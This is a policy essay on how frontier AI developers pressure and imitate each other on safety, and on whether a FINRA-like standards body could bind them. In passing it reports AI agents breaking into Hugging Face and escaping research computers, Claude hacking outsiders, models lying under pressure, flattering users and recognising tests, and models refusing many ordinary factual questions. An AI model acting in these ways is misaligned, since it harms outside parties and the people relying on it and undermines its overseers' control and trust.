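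Fear of losing staff may have mattered as much. Several of OpenAI's senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety group Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Political pressure is a weaker explanation. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August urging them to halt development, as Thairath Online reported, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) already described a partial pause that same day. OpenAI would not tell Reuters when the two weeks began.

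The break-in had also embarrassed OpenAI and exposed weaknesses in its own systems. A company that discovers its agents can get out of its research computers has selfish reasons to fix the problem, whatever its competitors are doing. The pause is therefore better evidence that developers will stop to deal with a danger in their own systems than that they will stop to protect the public from a product that works.

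OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after deciding that the model might be Critical. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the risks, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. According to a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), also titled *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki's position on rivals is that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that it cannot solve the problem alone and wants international coordination to enforce safety standards.

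Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day Pachocki's essay came out, OpenAI also reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. Two days later, it announced a result from an unreleased model more powerful than Astra. Pachocki may well mean what he wrote, but although OpenAI had slowed one kind of training for a while, it was still moving very fast.

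### Outside evaluators with company badges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and others had suffered similar though less severe incidents, and that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. A rival's accident thus led Anthropic to offer something new, when two months earlier it could easily have treated the break-in as a competitor's problem.

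Amodei offered to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

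*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. In early December it was still unclear whether OpenAI had let any in. Altman's promise shows how quickly a rival will publicly endorse a popular idea, but it is not yet evidence that the practice has spread. If OpenAI does follow through, it will be hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced it, because the White House accord of September also encouraged companies to take similar steps.

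OpenAI took one other step that looks expensive when it said it would hold off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic listed its shares in November. But OpenAI's operating losses were many times larger than Anthropic's, which gave it other reasons to wait.

Amodei's plan orders its steps by how much a company would give up. Anthropic is letting evaluators in without waiting for others, while shared limits on how fast AI improves have to wait for other companies and governments. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a reason to prefer coordination, but he is also admitting that a developer that slowed down alone could lose that advantage. Anthropic went somewhat further than the plan required when it disclosed in November that it had delayed some training. Amodei says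 his company has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead at many points, but outsiders have little way to check how much.

### What spreads and what waits

The table sorts the main cases by a rough estimate of what each measure costs the company that adopts it.

| Measure | Cost to the company | What other developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Low | At least 12 had one by the end of 2025, after a summit and with laws on the way |
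| Classifiers against help with weapons | Moderate | Some installed similar ones, by Anthropic's account |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Moderate, mainly in lost secrecy | OpenAI promised to follow |
| Refusing certain military uses | High, partly repaid in downloads | OpenAI agreed to supply the department within hours |
| Halting training for two weeks and postponing the largest run | High | Anthropic said it did not need to pause, and later disclosed a delay of its own |
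| Promising to pause whatever rivals do | Potentially ruinous | OpenAI made some safeguards adjustable, and Anthropic withdrew its promise |

Less burdensome measures spread more readily than more burdensome ones. This pattern is worth taking seriously, but it is tentative because it rests on only six cases, all chosen for their prominence. Laws and summits also helped spread the least burdensome measure, so competition cannot explain all of its success.

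OpenAI's pause is the exception, and it suggests that cost is only part of the explanation. Anthropic withdrew a promise about a danger that was still hypothetical, whereas OpenAI accepted the expense of a pause after a break-in by its own agents. A board can easily imagine its competitors ignoring a hypothetical risk, but it will find an actual break-in much harder to ignore. If that is right, each developer will tend to take expensive precautions only after its own accident, unless developers learn to treat a rival's accident as a warning, as Amodei urged.

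There is less evidence that retreats have spread between developers than that safeguards have. The only plausible case is Anthropic's revision, which followed OpenAI's clause, and there is no direct evidence that the clause caused it. But the two documents make retreats easier to copy from now on. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, and Anthropic is released from its promise to wait until it matches its competitors. If all of its competitors can show that their models are safe, Anthropic has to match them or delay. Its most demanding remaining promise therefore depends on having "strong evidence" about what happens inside other companies. Evaluators with badges at every developer could supply that evidence, which would make them more valuable than their modest price suggests. Evaluators at Anthropic alone could inform its rivals but couldn't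 give Anthropic the evidence it needs.

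## What public criticism between AI companies has achieved

A developer can also pressure a rival by criticising it in public, which is much easier than setting an example. Researchers at competing companies know what a good safety test looks like, so they notice when one is missing. They also gain if the rival looks bad, so readers have reason to discount what they say. Judging whether criticism worked requires finding out what the rival did next and whether it would have done the same anyway.

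### Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. The day before, its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler", so people were already watching the company closely. Within about a week, researchers at two rivals complained in public. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Barak said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. But readers did not have to trust him, since anyone could see that there was no card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It had not published the results.

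xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The card reported how often Grok 4 refused harmful requests, how often it lied under pressure, and how much it knew about biology, chemistry and hacking that an attacker could use. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 that autumn, it published their cards at about the same time as the models.

xAI published the model card its critics wanted, but it was also under other pressure. European Union rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to follow the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. It was also finishing its overdue safety framework that month. The criticism probably led xAI to publish the card sooner, but the company might have published one eventually without it.

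Publishing a card did not make xAI much more careful. About a week later, it released the coding model that broke the honesty limit in xAI's own framework. But outsiders could now criticize the company more precisely, because it had published a number they could hold it to.

Google had faced a similar dispute that spring, although journalists and policy researchers led the complaints rather than rivals. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, saying that the release was "experimental" and a card would follow when the model became generally available. A six-page card appeared on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "meager" and saw signs of a race to the bottom. Google published a longer version later that month. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises,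 which it denied.

Google had always said it would publish a card, so the complaints may have affected only how soon it did so and how much the card included. They did not settle when a new version of a model needs new tests, and Google faced the same objection over Deep Think in February 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Three months later, Barak, an OpenAI employee, criticised xAI for the same omission, though xAI's model was more capable.

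Critics can more easily force a company to publish a model card than to make it an honest one. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's concession about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Rivals that tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more cooperative kind of criticism in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August.

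OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning an attack. It also found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude on many of its tests, and that nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users.

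Anthropic's praise for o3 made its criticism of GPT-4o more believable, because a company that only wanted to embarrass its rival would have left the praise out. The exercise could also reveal problems that no reader of a system card could find, since each company used tests that the other had not designed.

It is harder to show that either company changed a model as a result. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released three weeks before the results came out, did better on flattery, false statements and misuse. But OpenAI must have been working on those problems before it received Anthropic's findings, and every developer tries to reduce them with each new model.

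The two companies were in a dispute at the time. In early August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of use, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. Rivals that distrust each other can therefore conduct a limited exchange, at least when they agree on the rules in advance and each has something to gain.

### Grading by outsiders

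The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes criticism of AI companies systematic. The Institute publishes it about twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

The Institute's staff collect evidence from system cards, policies, research papers, outside safety tests and news reports. They also send each company a 35-question survey about matters it may not have disclosed, such as whistleblower protections. For this edition they stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert grades companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages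 the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
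| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(The Institute's text also gives OpenAI a C+, but 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, doing more internal testing, allowing more outside testing, and offering rewards for finding flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. Embarrassment over its earlier D grade may have helped. But five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law explains at least part of the improvement.

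xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and its grade fell from D to F. The experts criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. They also found what one of them called "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. The drop of three places makes the change look larger than it was, since only 0.23 points separated fifth place from seventh.

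xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the Index began. Answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so if the experts weighted every indicator equally, full marks for answering would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That would have been enough to raise xAI from an F to a D-, without making any of its models safer.

### What companies improve when someone grades them

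A company that wants a better grade will look for the easiest way to get one. The Index gives each domain the same weight, so xAI could gain a third of a point by raising its grade either from D to B in information sharing or from F to C in existential safety, meaning its preparation for losing control of very advanced AI. Raising the information sharing grade would mostly take publishing documents and answering questions, while no company has scored above a D+ in existential safety.

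The grades fit this account. All nine companies did worse on existential safety than on information sharing. Meta's best grade was for its written framework, and its second worst was for current harms. The experts also found that several companies with good written protections for whistleblowers had treated critics badly. They said Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This pattern does not prove that the Index distorts companies' priorities, because documents are easier to produce than safe systems whether or not companies are graded.

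A good grade doesn't guarantee that a company is safe, and customers who look only at the grade can miss specific warnings. The Institute judged OpenAI the leader in risk assessment because it tested for a wide range of dangers and worked with many outside testers. In July 2026, the month the Index came out, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The experts had noted a related problem, that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's models only "after some period of broad internal use", and the Index advised the company to assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

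The Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It is also a campaigning organisation, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement the Institute itself organised in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company could reasonably reject the ban and still be careful, although a single indicator can't explain a large difference in grades.

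The Index is most useful where a good grade would be hard to fake. It would be a better guide to danger if companies could earn high marks for risk assessment only by letting independent experts check their tests. According to the Index, almost no company does this.

### Criticism from employees

Employees know more than outside graders, and some give up a lot to speak publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post on X about Anthropic and OpenAI: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted the post and reported that it had more than 115 million views by the next day and that Coxon had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. A researcher at a rival company benefits if Anthropic looks reckless, but Coxon gave up his shares when he resigned and criticized it.

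Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, then supported him in public without resigning. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His statement was unusually strong evidence because he was describing a weakness in his own field at his own company.

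Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for a slower pace of development and offered to let in outside evaluators. Coxon's post may have made the proposal more urgent, but he was probably not the main reason for it. Ball recounts that Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist had also published his own warning two days before Coxon's post. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in late July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI, and that Anthropic had joined them.

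An earlier resignation had even less visible effect. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety staff in February 2026, saying the team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'*, 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, their rival, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Reece (2026) quotes their argument that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", which would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. The two developers in the middle range of the earlier example face the same problem, since each does what it expects the other to do. The letter did not stop OpenAI from signing its own contract with the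 Pentagon, perhaps because the employees who signed the letter did not make decisions about contracts.

Employees have the most influence when a company is afraid of losing them. Fortune (2026) noted that September's critics were asking former colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep doing this work, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to describe their risks to investors.

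### Anthropic's answer to a critic

Criticism from outside the industry sometimes draws a detailed reply. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's answer. Amodei defended the revised safety policy as necessary for flexibility and described the company's spending on chips and computing power as ordinary business. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other matters better, including a remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and a letter to Congress, later partly retracted by Anthropic, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

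The third was a draft bill, leaked that autumn, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote at the end of November that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Critics of the draft had reason to be pleased, though they may have returned him to a position close to one he already held, since he had campaigned in 2025 against overriding state laws without a federal law to replace them.

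In the same reply, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism "basically every day". Calvin's list was easy to answer point by point because it named particular decisions. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late November Amodei accused rival chief executives of talking in slogans. A complaint that general gives its targets nothing specific to correct.

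### The argument that hostility destroys trust

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, thinks the company's hostility to its competitors has made the industry less safe. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) begins with a belief he once shared, that if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic and compromising on safety to stay at the frontier seems acceptable.

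That reasoning justifies Anthropic's speed only while its rivals seem worse, so the company has an incentive to think badly of them, and especially of Sam Altman. Zarkesh thinks the incentive also affects individuals, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might do harm. He came to see his own earlier view of Altman as "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

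Public criticism does harm when companies have to agree on something, such as a limit on the pace of development. A limit would affect each company differently, and every possible measure of progress has flaws. Even outside evaluators would have to make judgment calls, so each company would have to trust the others to follow the spirit of the agreement. A company that assumes the worst of its rivals can always find a plausible technical objection to a limit that would make it lose its lead.

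Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's decision in November to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text before its later training. Developers usually keep these figures private because they reveal how fast a company is improving. OpenAI released them as a possible basis for a shared limit, with no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" and thinks Amodei's essay dismissed it. He grants that OpenAI may prefer this measure out of self-interest, and that it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

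He also credits Anthropic with several sacrifices. It admitted outside evaluators, moved many researchers to safety work and delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

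The two-developer example shows how hostility could do the damage Zarkesh describes. When the winner would lose 400 in a disaster, a developer should test carefully only if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its rival will. If a year of insults lowers its estimate from 45% to 30%, it will start cutting tests even though its rival has not changed. Accurate criticism is different, because a developer needs to know if its rival really has stopped testing.

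There is some evidence against Zarkesh's argument. While relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were poor, Altman promised to match Amodei's offer of outside evaluators, and OpenAI published its perplexity losses. More than a thousand people at other companies asked for what Anthropic wanted, despite its isolation in July. A company can evidently imitate or disclose something without trusting its rivals, because it can do so alone and reverse course later. Zarkesh's argument is stronger for agreements that work only if everyone keeps them, such as a common limit on pace. The companies had no such agreement by early December.

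Amodei also criticises competitors more quietly, by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. In his second essay on pacing, he says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". The message is private and comes from someone the rival wanted to hire, so the rival can act on it without admitting a fault. Mowshowitz likes the method but warns that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

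A dispute inside OpenAI gives better evidence that some safety work needs private channels. In October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they broke its rules. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot monitor, which took long conversations with people outside OpenAI. Then the press published a leaked story about supposed new designs that would be harder to monitor. The three say they were not the source and that the story undermined their work on limits between companies. They also say the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to talk to outside experts. This is one side of an employment dispute, but the three had an obvious reason to want those conversations to continue, which the leak did not help.

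### When to criticise in public and when in private

Public criticism has worked best on failures that anyone can check and that the target can fix cheaply. The missing card for Grok 4 met both conditions. Anyone could see that it was missing without access to xAI's computers, and writing one was a small expense for a company that had already run the tests. Critics have had much less success when the remedy would make a company give up its lead. The Index called on Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, and Anthropic had not done so by December.

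Public attacks can also discourage honesty. Suppose a company discovers that its agents have broken into someone else's computers. Disclosing the break-in will cost it $20 million in lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 15% chance that the story will come out anyway and cost $100 million. Silence therefore costs $15 million on average, and the company keeps quiet. If rivals responded more gently to companies that confess, and disclosure cost only $10 million, the company would disclose. Critics could get the same result by saving their harshest attacks for concealment. If being found out cost $200 million, silence would cost $30 million on average, and the company would do better to disclose.

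OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models' escapes about a week apart, according to Fortune (2026), and both paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. Once one company had disclosed an escape, the other may have found it easier to do the same, though it may also have feared that someone would find out.

Nuclear operators avoid this problem by keeping INPO's ratings confidential. Confidential criticism suits problems that only insiders can see, such as managers who ignore bad news or tests that a model has learned to recognise. It works only if somebody can act on what the inspectors find, as the regulator eventually did at Peach Bottom. AI developers have no common insurer or regulator with that much power over them, so they could use confidential ratings to keep embarrassing facts from the public.

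AI companies could openly criticise each other for failures that outsiders can easily check, such as not publishing a system card, not returning a survey or not admitting evaluators. This wouldn't require access to anyone's secrets. What evaluators find inside a company should stay private long enough for the company to fix it. After a deadline agreed in advance, the evaluators should be free to publish any serious problem that remains, because a company has little reason to hurry if it knows its critics will never go public.

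## Whether a private standards body could bind AI rivals

If outside evaluators are to publish the problems a company fails to fix, someone has to choose the evaluators, set the deadline for fixes and punish companies that shut the evaluators out. American stockbrokers fund a private body that does similar work in their industry. In 2026 several people, including the head of Google DeepMind, proposed creating a body like it for AI.

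### How FINRA binds brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. They are broker-dealers, firms that trade shares and bonds for customers or for themselves. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that FINRA differs from an ordinary trade association because membership is compulsory, its rules have the force of law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Members can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

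The penalties are strong because membership is compulsory. With few exceptions, a broker that FINRA expels can no longer sell securities to the public. In the earlier pledge example, a careless firm that stood to lose only its reputation, worth 10, would cheat unless auditors had more than an 80% chance of catching it. If expulsion cost it a business worth 200, a chance of just over 4% would deter it.

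Congress authorised FINRA's forerunner, the National Association of Securities Dealers, in 1938, but brokers could legally stay out of it until 1983. Staying out was expensive, because the law let members deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. An AI standards body could put similar pressure on developers if cloud companies charged uncertified ones more for computing power, though it would probably need the same permission from Congress.

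FINRA's record is mixed. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, then its largest penalty, for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of the market. The penalty was roughly 7% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue. But FINRA and its forerunner inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering the enormous fraud he was running from the same building. Madoff was an insider who had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. The SEC also missed the fraud despite repeated complaints, so adding a second layer of supervision does not always fix failures in the first.

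*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who misbehaved lost their jobs, but many then found work at other firms, which tended to have worse records themselves. Nobody knows how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside it.

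### From a supervised body to a private one

Thomas proposed a federally supervised body of this kind for AI in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June, and Google's used the FINRA structure. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise, and told Axios he wanted it working before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator, modelled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC.

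An ordinary government agency could in theory do the same job, but Thomas doubts that Congress would let it. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, which the civil service does not pay, and an agency has to follow slow rulemaking procedures. He adds that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board could be harder for politicians to control than a public one.

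Thomas's design tries to keep the largest companies from controlling the board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Developers would elect the industry members, while a new independent member would need support from both groups. The supervisor, rather than the board, would decide which developers have to join, starting with any that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It could also ask for a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the body failed to respond adequately. Thomas thinks that without this threat, the members would write one set of rules and stop.

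Enforcement would consist mostly of inspections. The body's staff would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff would use them, which would cover the kind of system that escaped from OpenAI in July. The body could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would impose large fines and suspend models already on the market.

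Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. This is only partly convincing, because three companies that all have awkward incidents to explain might prefer to go easy on one another, as the chemical companies did for a decade. A better safeguard in his design is that the supervisor could punish the body for failing to enforce its rules.

Meanwhile, the White House plan stalled. By Stan's account, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg had advised the president against an industry standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, but it is unclear whether his advice caused the plan to stall.

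### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a shared standards body before Amodei called for coordination in September, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December there was no public sign that it had launched.

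The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers remain unsettled. The three companies modeled it on FINRA, which can bind a firm against its will because it has the backing of a law and a supervisor. Without them, the Authority would lack that power.

A private standards body would do reasonably well at letting members see each other's conduct. Certified auditors would be better than companies grading themselves, provided developers cannot choose the most lenient auditor. Anthropic's experience suggests that outside assessors can also give the public useful information. The company agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with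 AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The Authority's weak point is its penalties. It could withdraw a certificate or publish the name of a company that broke the rules, but the company could go on training and selling models. The certificate would matter more if large customers insisted on it. Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from developers that meet approved standards, which it could do without waiting for Congress. The Pentagon dispute is a warning about relying on government purchasing, because a government that wants fewer restrictions can use its contracts to punish cautious developers.

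The reported plan names only three companies. Meta's chief executive has opposed the idea, and nothing would oblige Meta or xAI to join. The plan also would not bind Chinese developers or others that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Certifying Claude would not stop users from removing the safeguards on those models.

Thomas would regulate these models through the companies that make them available in the United States. Cloud providers could not offer a foreign model until the body had certified it. An open-weight model would have to be on a public register, and any business using it would have to swear that it had not weakened the safeguards. He concedes that a determined individual could still get around the rules, but he expects the rules to cover most business use. A private body could not impose these rules alone, because it has no authority over cloud providers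 that are not members.

Meta is evidently willing to make some shared promises. It and xAI were among the six companies that signed the White House accord in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It carried no penalties, and it attracted developers that the plan for a standards body had not. Open Magazine adds that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

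The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are even less demanding. King Charles III brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed. The ten principles call for human accountability and "prudence at the frontier", among other things. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped develop them. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

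Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that critics could still quote the principles back at the companies later. In 1979, lawyers for Canadian chemical companies had a similar worry about their industry's one-page statement. But it is hard to show that anyone has broken a promise to be prudent. Critics could make more use of what OpenAI's George Osborne said to mark the launch, that developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress".

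| | Who can stay out | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Almost no broker that deals with the public | FINRA's inspectors, under the SEC | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Any developer | Auditors it certifies | Not announced |
| White House accord | Any developer | Internal and outside auditors, company boards | None in law so far |
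| Dumfries House Principles | Any developer | Nobody | None |

### What rivals may lawfully agree on

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may usually agree on technical standards, such as how to test a boiler, if the process is open and they do not use it to fix prices or shut out a rival. A shared test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, or a shared form for reporting incidents, should therefore be fairly safe legally.

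A limit on pace is much riskier. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy designs that endangered the public. The Court rejected this argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise for a particular industry. AI developers that privately agreed to delay their next models would be making nearly the same argument. They might have better evidence of danger, but they could not be sure that it would be enough.

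Punishment raises the same problem. If the three companies asked every cloud provider to refuse to serve a developer that had failed its audit, that developer could call it a boycott.

Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin working on safety. He is right about steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, publishing test results or delaying its own training. Legal risk therefore does not excuse a developer that has done none of these. But these are also the steps a company can most easily drop, and a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead.

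Thomas suggests two ways to make joint action lawful. Congress could include an antitrust exception for safety in the law that sets up the body. The president could act more quickly by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. This route needs the support of an administration that has already let one draft order stall. A government could also avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

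### Whether the large firms would write rules for themselves

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control of the regulator that is supposed to control them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that the company's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture.

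A rule can favour large firms even if it treats everyone alike. Suppose a required audit costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. The large firm might welcome the audit for that reason, even if it did nothing for safety.

Established companies have abused standards bodies before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic conduit, which an influential American fire-safety code was about to allow. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting, and they narrowly won. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that they could be held liable under antitrust law. Plastic conduit may well have raised real questions about fire, which made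 the tactic hard to distinguish from an honest safety argument.

The usual defence is that AI rules can exempt small firms. When Sacks made his charge, Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported California's law even though its main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that small would pay nothing in the audit example. But an exemption based on revenue could also exempt a well-funded newcomer that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers.

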